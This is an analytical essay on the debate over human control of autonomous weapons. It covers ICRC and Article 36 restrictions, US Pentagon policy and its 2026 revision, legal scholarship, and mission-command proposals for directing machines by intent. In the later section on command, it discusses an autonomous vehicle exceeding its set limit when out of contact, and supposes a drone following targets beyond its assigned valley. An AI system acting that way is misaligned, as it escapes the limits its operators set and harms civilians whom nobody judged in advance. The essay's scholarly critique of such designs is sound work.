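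A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage from a wrong assumption and makes it simpler to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The ICRC says that users must weigh each strike separately unless the strikes belong to one larger attack, such as several loitering munitions striking the radars of a single air-defence system. If there are six unrelated launchers in the valley, the commander must weigh six strikes separately in advance, without knowing where any of the launchers will be. Article 36 would have commanders consider the size of the warhead too, because a large explosion means they must know more about the target's surroundings.

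Control over the weapon's surroundings is probably the most important limit. If there are no civilians or civilian objects in the area, the weapon cannot hit one through a mistaken match, and there is no civilian harm to weigh. This is useful because weighing civilian harm is so hard to automate. As SIPRI explains, nobody can say how many civilian lives a given military advantage is worth, and many experts think that calculations cannot replace the human decision. A commander who keeps the weapon away from civilians does not have to leave that decision to a machine or make it without the necessary information.

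Supervision covers cases that the other limits fail to prevent. The ICRC wants users to be able to watch the weapon, step in and switch it off in time, as far as this is feasible. Where this is not feasible, it says the weapon must have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

### Military by nature and military by use

The limit on target type is the most controversial of the ICRC's restrictions. An object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military by nature. A hotel that houses troops is military by use, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may temporarily become a military objective too. The law lets commanders attack any such object while it helps the enemy's military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage. The ICRC would nevertheless allow autonomous weapons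 to attack only objects that are military by nature.

It gives two main reasons. Objects that are military by nature keep that status for longer, whereas a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while it is used for that purpose. Inherently military objects are also easier to recognise. A weapon that detects a particular type of enemy submarine by sound is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but a weapon that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers drive could easily hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. The trucks differ in who is using them, which a machine cannot see.

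The ICRC (2022) earlier offered limiting targets to military objectives by nature only as an example of what states might do. In its current papers, the ICRC makes this restriction a requirement.

The ICRC claims only that the status of objects that are military by nature is "less variable" and that attacking them carries a lower risk. A tank that its crew has abandoned, or that now stands in a museum, still has the shape of a tank, but destroying it may bring no military advantage. Restricting targets by type also does not protect civilians nearby. The launcher parked beside the farm is as military as a warship, but attacking it would still endanger the family in the farmhouse. Supporters of the second view therefore cannot rely on target type alone, which is why the ICRC adds limits on area, time and the presence of civilians.

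None of this is binding yet. A UN expert group meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its draft report of July 2026 had no ban on targeting people, and it left out a rule in earlier drafts that limited targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed wording to add both, though the ICRC thought the draft strong enough to begin negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wanted negotiators to take up a ban on anti-personnel systems. But the treaty's review conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. States agreed instead to "elaborate,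 by consensus, an instrument". Its legal status remains unsettled, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

### Article 36's rules for target profiles

In his 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes suggested attaching rules to the target profile, because every weapon of this kind has one, whatever its technology. Apart from the ban on profiles that represent people, his main proposals are:

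1. A weapon may not change its target profile, or create a new one, during use. The commander's legal judgement was about the old profile and does not carry over to another. Staff could still load a different profile between uses if the military has approved it and the commander understands it.
2. Users must understand the profile, including what it will match by mistake. Suppose engineers test a heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. The commander has learned nothing about whether it will also target buses. Machine learning makes this worse, because the objects that fool such a system may not look to a human anything like the target.
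3. Users must control the area, the duration and the number of strikes so that they can meet their legal duties, and the weapon must operate soon enough after the legal judgement for that judgement still to apply.
4. Users may not assume, when they judge an attack, that the weapon will recognise civilians and avoid them.

The fourth rule allows a weapon to have a feature that holds fire near protected objects, but commanders may not count on it. This may seem odd, since a weapon that held fire near an ambulance would seem safer than one that did not. Moyes argues that the law presumes things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas if a weapon used a list of protected objects, civilians would in effect have to look like something on the list to be spared. He also expects commanders who trust such a feature to use force where they would otherwise have held back. He is less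 concerned about a ship's missile defences that stop firing when an aircraft crosses their path, because few kinds of protected object are likely to appear there and their radar signatures are easy to identify.

The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, but Moyes, writing for Article 36, would not. He suggests that if a profile matches both civilian and military objects, nobody should use it where the two are mixed. Under this approach, a weapon that attacks any truck could be acceptable on a desert road with only enemy trucks, but the ICRC's rule would exclude it.

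### A military lawyer's version

Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposed a more flexible test. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thought that autonomous weapons did not inherently break the laws of war but were new enough to need a further standard. He called "meaningful human control" useless, and potentially harmful, until someone says what it means in practice. Lawyers reviewing a weapon would assess three factors:

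- *Time*: how long the weapon could go between the last moment a human can abort or divert it and its last possible strike.
- *Geography*: how large an area it could strike in, and what kind of area it is.
- *Discernment*: how well it picks out the right target, and takes account of the circumstances, before it strikes.

Cook would weigh these together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two has to do very well on the rest. He applied the test to several weapons.

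| Weapon | Time | Geography | Discernment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Virtually unlimited | A few feet each, but armies lay them over large areas | None | Likely to fail unless used only where there are no civilians and removed afterwards |
| AMRAAM, a guided air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km, high in the air | Tracks only the target chosen for it | Scores well |
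| Planned unmanned vessel for hunting submarines | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, but presumably narrow | In between; regular contact with an operator or a smaller patrol area would help |

Trade-offs between two factors are easier to defend when both guard against the same problem. A weapon that stays active for longer, for example, can reasonably make up for it by searching a smaller or emptier area. Accurate target recognition is a weaker justification for a long mission, because after 60 days at sea the submarine hunter might still recognise an enemy submarine perfectly but would have no information about a ceasefire signed the week before. Cook's example of excellent discernment is a drone that looks for one specific high-value target and itself checks that civilian damage will stay within a limit set before launch. Under Moyes's fourth rule, a commander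 could not rely on that check, and if the target were a person, the ICRC would ban the weapon outright.

Cook admits that his test leaves a large grey area, which states would probably exploit. He replies that the rule of proportionality is just as vague, and that lawyers everywhere are used to weighing several factors. This is a good reason to think that lawyers could apply the test, but a weaker reason to think that rival states would reach the same answer about each other's weapons.

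### Who sets the numbers?

None of these proposals sets a limit in hours or square kilometres. Moyes concedes that any figures for the number and scale of strikes would be "perhaps inevitably arbitrary", and he prefers a general duty on the commander. There is good reason to avoid fixed figures, because an hour is a short time over open sea but a very long one in a busy street. But a general duty leaves the limits to the commander's own side, which benefits from setting them loosely. Moyes feared that militaries would stretch the meaning of "an attack" to suit their weapons, and they could stretch a duty to keep the area "controlled" in the same way.

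States have sometimes accepted an arbitrary number because it was clear. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does not ban a weapon with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. A treaty on autonomous weapons could set similar maximums for particular kinds of weapon and still require commanders to choose tighter limits when circumstances call for them.

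### Too loose or too tight?

Critics who find the limits too loose can point to landmines. States tried to make mines safer by restricting them in 1980 and again in 1996, when the rules included fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay active. Most states decided that this had not worked for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The ICRC itself concludes from this history that restrictions are inadequate for weapons triggered by people, which it wants to ban. But keeping civilians out of an area can fail whatever the weapon targets, because fences decay and guards may have to flee. Moyes warns that such measures can also shift the burden onto civilians by making them responsible for staying away. Supporters of the limits can reply that a commander who cannot be confident of keeping civilians out must not activate the weapon, but this rule protects civilians only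 if commanders are honest about how confident they are.

For many militaries, the limits would be too tight. Cook describes three situations in which they may want weapons that act without an operator: when an attack comes too fast for human reactions, when too many missiles or drones arrive at once, and when jamming or the need for secrecy prevents communication. The first two mostly concern defence against incoming weapons, which are military by nature and so within the ICRC's limit on targets. But Iron Dome protects towns, and the ICRC's rule against use where civilians are present would, read literally, forbid this. The rule makes more sense if it applies to the airspace where the interception happens, although debris still falls on whatever is below.

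The limits restrict militaries most in the third situation. Under them, a drone sent behind enemy lines without a radio link could hunt tanks in open country, but not an armed group's pickup trucks, or anything in an inhabited town. The ICRC replies that its restrictions match what most militaries already do, and that earlier bans on anti-personnel weapons did not stop states from developing similar weapons for use against objects. The appeal to current practice is getting weaker, however. The ICRC itself reports that militaries are widening the range of targets and situations, and the Russian V2U may be an example. This is one reason it wants a treaty soon, since militaries that would give up little by accepting a restriction today may have to give up much more once they have built their plans around such weapons.

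Cook also repeats Horowitz and Scharre's objection to standards that long-accepted weapons could not meet. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the ICRC's limits, because they cover only weapons that select their own targets, and they require a human to be able to intervene only where that is feasible. An army fighting in a town could still use artillery, guided bombs and remotely piloted drones, subject to the ordinary laws of war. Where civilians are present, the ICRC's position is therefore close to the first view, because it leaves available only weapons that a human has to aim.

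## Third view: any division of work between human and machine will do if the attack is lawful

Supporters of the third view accept that a commander will often need tight limits on area, time and target type, but they object to making any fixed set of limits or level of specificity a condition of human control. In their view, how much an order must spell out depends on the intelligence behind the attack, the weapon's test record, the surroundings, and whether someone can still call the attack off. An order to attack any launcher found in a given area may be reckless if the area is farmland but unobjectionable if it is an empty salt flat.

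Some attacks on specific places have gone badly wrong, which gives this view some support. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes the error to reportedly outdated data. If a person picked that building from a list, the attack would have satisfied a rule that a human must choose each target.

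The third view accepts any division of work between human and machine, provided the attack is lawful and is one the commander intended. An attack can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, an enemy radar is a lawful target, but a commander may want to leave it standing because her analysts are listening to it. If a weapon destroyed the radar anyway, the attack would be lawful but outside her control.

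### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires developers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions about force. The wording is loose because, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), no single level of judgement suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. Human judgement here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it, and people can make many of these decisions before launch.

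The directive sets stricter requirements for performance. Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone sent to hunt launchers until noon would have to stop at noon or get the operator's approval to continue. But the directive doesn't limit how long the period or how large the area can be.

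It also sets no minimum level of specificity, although specificity affects how much scrutiny a weapon receives. A weapon that engages only targets or target groups selected by a human needs no special approval. Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. This applies even if the weapon also has a mode in which a human selects the target. The main exception is for supervised weapons that defend bases, vessels or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. If developers substantially change an approved weapon's intended targets or surroundings, it may have to go through the review again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

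All this makes the American approach more specific than the word "appropriate" suggests. However, the senior officials approve a weapon and its intended uses, not each order. The commander who later decides how large a valley to assign must take "appropriate care" and follow the law, the safety rules and the rules of engagement, but has no set figure for its size.

### The revision ordered in 2026

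On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum criticizes earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone that has lost its radio link might not meet that definition, depending on how "as needed" is interpreted.

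The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since, so the 2023 directive is the latest version available.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had already pointed out while the 2012 version was in force that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 version does not require a human in the loop either, since it sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without further human input.

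A Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would put the standard into law by requiring the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive requires weapons designed to allow judgement, whereas the bill would require people to use it. But NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would look like.

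In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States argued against defining these weapons by levels of autonomy. It repeated a point from one of its 2017 working papers, that the legal question is how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, not how sophisticated the machine is. When the expert group met again in March 2026, several states pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American representatives again declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain operations.

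The rival wording also sets no fixed threshold. One of the questions before the group in 2025, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was which contextual factors should determine the amount and timing of human control. States that want a binding rule therefore still have to settle much of what it would require.

### Looking beyond the last instruction

If control means that an attack is lawful and intended, the last instruction to the weapon may be a poor measure of it. Roorda made this argument in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015). He pointed out that distinction and proportionality bind the people who use a weapon, so the weapon does not have to be able to apply them. In NATO's targeting process, the staff who match a target with a means of attack can decide whether an autonomous weapon is suitable and what limits it needs. If they cannot foresee its effects well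 enough, they must choose another means of attack.

Ekelhof added a comparison with ordinary air strikes in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The pilot of a modern fighter may release a guided bomb at coordinates that other people worked out, when cloud hides the building. The pilot has not chosen the target and may know little about it, so the pilot alone has little control. The knowledge and the decisions are spread across a whole organisation. Like Horowitz and Scharre, Ekelhof objects to holding autonomous weapons to a standard that accepted weapons do not meet.

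This is a good argument against judging control from the wording of an order. "Strike these coordinates" and "attack any launcher in the valley" may each come after weeks of careful work or after none. But spreading control across an organisation also makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose an analyst marks a building as a barracks, a lawyer checks the legal status of barracks, and a planner chooses a bomb that suits one. All three have done their jobs, but only the analyst had any reason to ask whether the building is still a barracks. Adding steps helps only if at least one later step can bring in new information. Once the order to attack any launcher has been given, the weapon's sensor may be the only remaining source of new information.

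If control lies in the whole process, testing the drone alone is not enough, which supporters of this argument may find inconvenient. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. If the Pentagon's reviews took this approach, they could also cover decision-support systems, which the directive on autonomous weapons does not currently cover.

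### The law describes tasks

Several lawyers base the third view on the text of the law. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including verifying targets, but it does not specify how they must do so. Commanders already verify targets using radar, satellite images and reports from people they have never met. If a commander has good evidence that a weapon's sensors will check a target at least as reliably, using the weapon seems to be another way to fulfil this duty.

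*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (McFarland 2020) starts from the same premise as Moyes, that legal duties stay with the people who use an autonomous weapon, however complex its software. Autonomy changes when those people make their decisions and what they need to know, because they have to settle in advance what a soldier would settle on the spot.

Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, also held that the law does not require a human to take every targeting decision. He thought machines might have advantages, because they do not act from fear or hatred and can wait longer before firing. But he thought proportionality would be a serious obstacle. The military advantage of destroying a launcher depends on what both sides plan to do next, so a weapon that assessed that advantage itself would need constant updates on those plans.

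Boothby, a former legal adviser to the Royal Air Force, was similarly cautious in *How Far Will the Law Allow Unmanned Targeting to Go?* (2013). He doubted that machines could make the evaluative judgements the law requires, but thought that planners could sometimes make them in advance, for example when a weapon searches a remote area for a short time. In practice, this leads to limits close to those of the second view. But Boothby's limits follow from what the weapon cannot do, so better weapons would need fewer of them, whereas the ICRC would still keep its limits as rules.

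The textual argument is strongest for tasks that have a factual answer, such as identifying whether an object is a launcher. It is weaker where it relies on the law not mentioning machines. When states wrote the Protocol in the 1970s, they had little reason to specify that a human must do the judging, so the omission does not show that they would have allowed anything else. Moyes concludes from the same provisions that people must apply legal judgement case by case. The disagreement is about what it means to "decide upon" an attack. A class order can be enough if a commander decides upon each strike by approving the conditions for it, but usually not if deciding requires some thought about the objective itself.

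The case of the bus garage that stops holding shells on Thursday is compatible with both views. Someone who thinks the task can be delegated would say that the weapon must detect the change, receive an update about it, or stop operating before it is likely to happen. A weapon that does none of these has not performed the task, and the person who sent it has broken the law.

### Three ways to put the view into practice

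Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, drew on earlier proposals to identify five elements of control that a military could work with. In the case of the launchers, they would mean roughly the following:

- *Awareness*: the commander knows what the drone can recognise, what confuses it and who lives in the valley.
- *Weaponeering*: staff choose a drone and warhead that suit launchers and set them up for the task.
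- *Context control*: the commander limits where and when the drone operates, or waits until conditions suit it.
- *Prediction*: the commander can foresee what the drone is likely to do there, including its likely mistakes.
- *Accountability*: someone answers for the decision to send it.

Specificity affects several of the five elements, though it is not one of them. A narrower order makes the drone's behaviour easier to predict, but so does a better map of the valley. Kwik's approach therefore gives a commander several ways to repair a weak plan. It also gives a clear reason to reject a plan if the commander cannot predict the drone's effects well enough to judge them, even if the commander has good intentions and a named officer would take the blame.

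*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) defends leaving the standard open. States could agree on the phrase because it was vague, and a vague standard can adapt to weapons nobody has yet built. To stop states from interpreting the phrase so loosely that it requires nothing, Crootof would use the existing laws of war as a floor, so that no reading of "meaningful human control" may permit what those laws forbid. The floor also counts against some strict readings. If a human approving every shot would be slower and less accurate than the weapon alone, requiring that approval could conflict with the duty to spare civilians.

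Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, would move the human contribution further from the battlefield. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings argues for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. People under fire are slow and make mistakes, so having a person present when force is used does not guarantee a good decision. Cummings would instead require proof, through rigorous testing, that the weapon performs better than humans would in similar circumstances.

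Certification would give the public something to check, which "appropriate" judgement does not, but it would require a great deal of testing. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and an enemy who learns how the weapon recognises launchers will try to change those conditions. Testing may be manageable for use over open sea, but for use in a town, testers would struggle even to list the situations they need to sample.

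### Does human control add anything?

If lawful results are all that matter, a human seems useful only while humans get better results than machines. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that in close ground combat machines cannot take over the decision at all. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

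Ramos knows that the story is weak support for human judgement. He accepts that software able to compare the reports and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants software to inform the decision rather than make it, because soldiers in a ruined street have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where conditions are less confusing.

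A supporter of the third view can accept nearly all of this. If no machine can read people's intentions in a street, sending one there to choose targets would be unlawful, and no separate principle of human control is needed to forbid it. Ramos denies that more data and computing power will close the gap, but his own case cannot establish that, because it shows one human failing even with good information and includes no comparison with a machine.

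His other point is harder to answer. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Supporters of certification can also name a responsible person, such as the commander who launched the weapon or the official who approved it. But an official who certified a weapon with an error rate of one in a thousand has accepted in advance that it will sometimes hit the wrong thing. It can then kill people without anyone having made a bad decision about them.

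Proportionality offers a better reply to the charge that the third view makes humans dispensable. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker expects, so its lawfulness depends partly on someone's reasonable judgement beforehand. An attack that kills no civilians may still have been unlawful if the commander had good reason to expect it to kill many. Results alone therefore cannot show that the law was followed, and the third view still requires a human judgement somewhere in the process, though not about each object.

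That reply does not cover Orwell's half-dressed soldier. Killing him would have been lawful, and the commander might well have intended it. Anyone who thinks something would be lost if no one could spare him wants more than lawful, intended attacks, and so has to reject the third view or add to it.

### Can a state call any order sufficient?

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities when it kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the 2012 directive. For example, a state could order a fleet of drones to destroy "enemy air defences" anywhere in a province for a month, and declare that the commander's approval was all the judgement this situation required. The word "appropriate" does not show that the state is wrong.

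The requirement that weapons act as commanders intend does not help much either. It is demanding when the commander wants something definite, but gets easier to meet as the intention gets vaguer, because more outcomes are consistent with it. If the commander intended only to destroy "air defences" in general, destroying a radar beside a hospital fits that intention as well as destroying one on a bare hill.

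Crootof's floor does better, because it is hard to see how anyone could verify the targets or estimate the harm to civilians over a whole province and a month, so the order would probably be unlawful whatever the state called it. Supporters can add that open standards are normal in law. Courts and armies work with "reasonable", "feasible" and "excessive", though nobody has put a number on any of them.

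Two weaknesses remain. Lawyers disagree about what the law requires at a minimum. Moyes and Boothby read the same articles and reach different conclusions about class orders, so a state can choose the reading that suits its weapons. The state also judges whether its own attacks are lawful, mostly in secret and under a policy it can rewrite. In the United States, Congress has imposed some checks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, notify Congress of any waiver, and report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Few of these checks would help an outsider or an enemy civilian find out whether a particular order had been specific enough.

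Human Rights Watch (2026) therefore wants a treaty to prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and says it cares less about which term states use. It also objected when the drafters removed a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. Supporters of the third view have good reason to want that requirement back, because their case depends on commanders knowing what a weapon will do. Without the requirement, other states have little basis for believing that commanders know this.

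## Fourth view: commanders should state their intent and let the machine work out the target

Commanders rarely know exactly what their human subordinates will do, and many armies prefer it that way. Under an approach called mission command, a commander tells a subordinate what to achieve, why it matters and which limits to respect, then lets the subordinate choose the method. Supporters of the fourth view think commanders could direct machines the same way. The machine would work out which targets to strike, but humans would remain in control because the attack would serve the commander's stated purpose and stay within the limits set.

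### Why armies leave the method open

The practice began in the Prussian army some 150 years ago, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). NATO now treats it as its general philosophy of command, though Western armies differ considerably in how they apply it. It depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state. Subordinates then have a duty to use "disciplined initiative". They may depart from the plan when circumstances change, as long as they serve the intent and stay within its limits.

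Detailed plans tend to fail once the enemy reacts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) cites the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who warned that no plan is certain to hold beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. It also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where the British followed a detailed, phased plan and nearly met with disaster.

Supporters of this view can make a strong argument from the bus garage that holds shells on Monday but not on Thursday. A weapon ordered to destroy the garage on Thursday will do so even though the shells are gone, but a lieutenant ordered to cut off the enemy's supply of shells would see no reason to attack it. If a machine could follow a purpose as well as the lieutenant does, a looser order might protect civilians better than a precise one. But the machine would have to find out that the shells had gone and recognise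 that this removed the reason for the attack.

### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt argues that people cannot think carefully at the speed of some machines. A defensive system may fire before anyone understands the threat. An uncrewed vessel may cross an empty ocean so slowly that its operator stops paying attention, and a swarm may do too many things at once for anyone to follow. Devitt therefore proposes that the commander do the thinking beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive".

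The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. The military version would work roughly as follows:

1. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers. They collect what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather, and build a digital model of the mission.
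2. They run the mission many times at a pace people can follow, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones.
3. They decide what the system may do in each scenario and what conditions must trigger each action. They also check in simulation that it receives and carries out its orders properly.
4. The commander signs the directive. More senior commanders must understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.
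5. Once out of contact, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and takes only authorised actions. It keeps a record, which it hands over when contact resumes.

The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it is known to work, and the types of mission it may carry out. It would also set out the applicable law, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep. For a drone hunting launchers, it might authorise attacks on two types of launcher, forbid any attack near an occupied building, and order the drone home in fog. Devitt thinks commanders must plan for inaction too. For example, they might have to decide whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat full of its own country's citizens if doing so would give away its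 position.

The directive would also make the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander responsible for the behaviour the directive authorises. Troops working beside the machine might have a duty to watch it and intervene. Devitt adds that commanders can bear this responsibility only if they decide freely, have the skills for the task and know the relevant facts. If staff give a commander selective information to get a signature, the directive is as doubtful as a patient's consent to an operation the surgeon misdescribed.

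Devitt argues only that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have such a directive, not that these weapons are justified in general. Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a lot of evidence that they fail to improve important outcomes, partly because illnesses rarely follow the scenarios people discussed. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind or depart from its authorised actions.

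This reply addresses disobedience but not surprise, and armies adopted mission command mainly to cope with surprise. Devitt accepts that orders to machines will probably need far more detail than orders to people, with many options and decision paths written out in advance. An advance control directive is therefore closer to the second view than its name suggests, because the commander sets conditions and limits that the machine has little freedom to interpret.

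### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine much more freedom. In their model, the commander states the intent and the machine works out how to achieve it, perhaps by dividing the task among other machines. They give several reasons for preferring command to control:

- Constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or attack.
- Waiting for a human loses the speed that makes autonomy useful, so it is paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them until a human can supervise everything.
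- Armies already assign legal and institutional responsibility through the chain of command, not to whoever happens to be at the controls.

The first two reasons apply only to a strict kind of control. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre's three components do not include the ability to intervene, so someone could accept all of Hepworth and colleagues' points about jamming and speed and still ask for meaningful human control in Horowitz and Scharre's weaker sense.

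They illustrate their model with a fictional rescue. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and enemy missiles keep aircraft away. A medic loads the soldier onto an uncrewed ground vehicle, and the commander tells the vehicle, in ordinary speech, to reach a surgeon. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly hidden one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks for a notification and a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

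When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and simply reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle tries to send a message but has no signal, so it takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, because the vehicle exceeded its limit to save the soldier. A sensible human driver would probably have done the same. But even this short order is ambiguous. The commander asked only to be notified, while Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5% as a limit on what the vehicle may decide alone.

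The same behaviour would be far more dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a drone loses its link, infers that the launchers have moved to the next valley, and follows them there. The commander may know which farms in the first valley are occupied but nothing about the second. Limits on area and time don't help the commander judge strikes in advance if the weapon may override them whenever it calculates that the mission requires it. The Pentagon's directive would require the weapon to break off or request human input first. The commander's later approval also matters less for a strike, because nobody can undo it.

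Hepworth and colleagues want designers to give the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the law, ethics and doctrine that shape a commander's decisions. They do not try to predict everything it will do. The ICRC might consider a weapon built this way unpredictable, and therefore want it banned, if its user could not foresee which targets it would choose.

### Britain's definition of autonomy

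Britain once made the ability to understand intent part of its definition of autonomy. *JDP 0-30.2*, a doctrine publication that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in 2017 and has since withdrawn, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action to bring about a desired state. It classed a system that followed predefined rules as merely automated. The ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that such weapons were unlikely to exist for many years, if ever.

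A weapon could therefore find and attack targets by itself without counting as autonomous. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* objected that this definition left developers free to build weapons whose computers repeatedly chose targets, provided nobody claimed that the weapons "understand" anything. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, supported the criticisms that the definition set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar and that it differed from those of many other states.

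An attack in July 2026 strengthened Article 36's objection by showing that a drone can kill civilians without understanding anyone's intent. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes how a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, in what was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

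The UK Ministry of Defence's position began to shift in 2018, and Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed some flexibility in a new concept note. An annex to the ministry's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) focused on what people do rather than on what the machine understands. It treated weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* welcomed the recognition that some limit was needed but found the policy short on detail.

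The UK Government used the same phrase in a 2024 submission to the UN. It said it had no fully autonomous weapons, which it now defined as weapons operating without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* reprints the committee's earlier complaint that the lack of an operational definition made it hard to form meaningful policy. In UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), a minister's October answer about international cooperation, the government again promised "safe, legal and ethical" military AI in general terms. It is therefore unclear whether Britain would count a statement of intent as enough human involvement in a strike.

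### What a commander trusts in a lieutenant

A commander who gives a lieutenant a broad order relies heavily on their shared background. They have had similar training, and both knew a great deal about people before they joined the army, so the commander does not have to explain that "clear the valley of launchers" excludes burning down the village where the crews might sleep.

A machine could acquire some of this background. Engineers can train it on doctrine and past orders, and language models already absorb much ordinary knowledge from text, though how well they follow orders in ordinary language has to be tested. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". Orders by intent make this sensible rule hard to satisfy, because testers can count how often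 a drone recognises a launcher but will find it much harder to measure how well it applies a purpose to situations they did not think to test.

Familiar behaviour can also make a machine seem to understand more than it does. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because it has learned to give too much weight to familiar data. Soldiers might mistake this for loyalty. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot take part in mutual trust, since it does not trust the commander, but they think commanders can have enough confidence in it within set limits.

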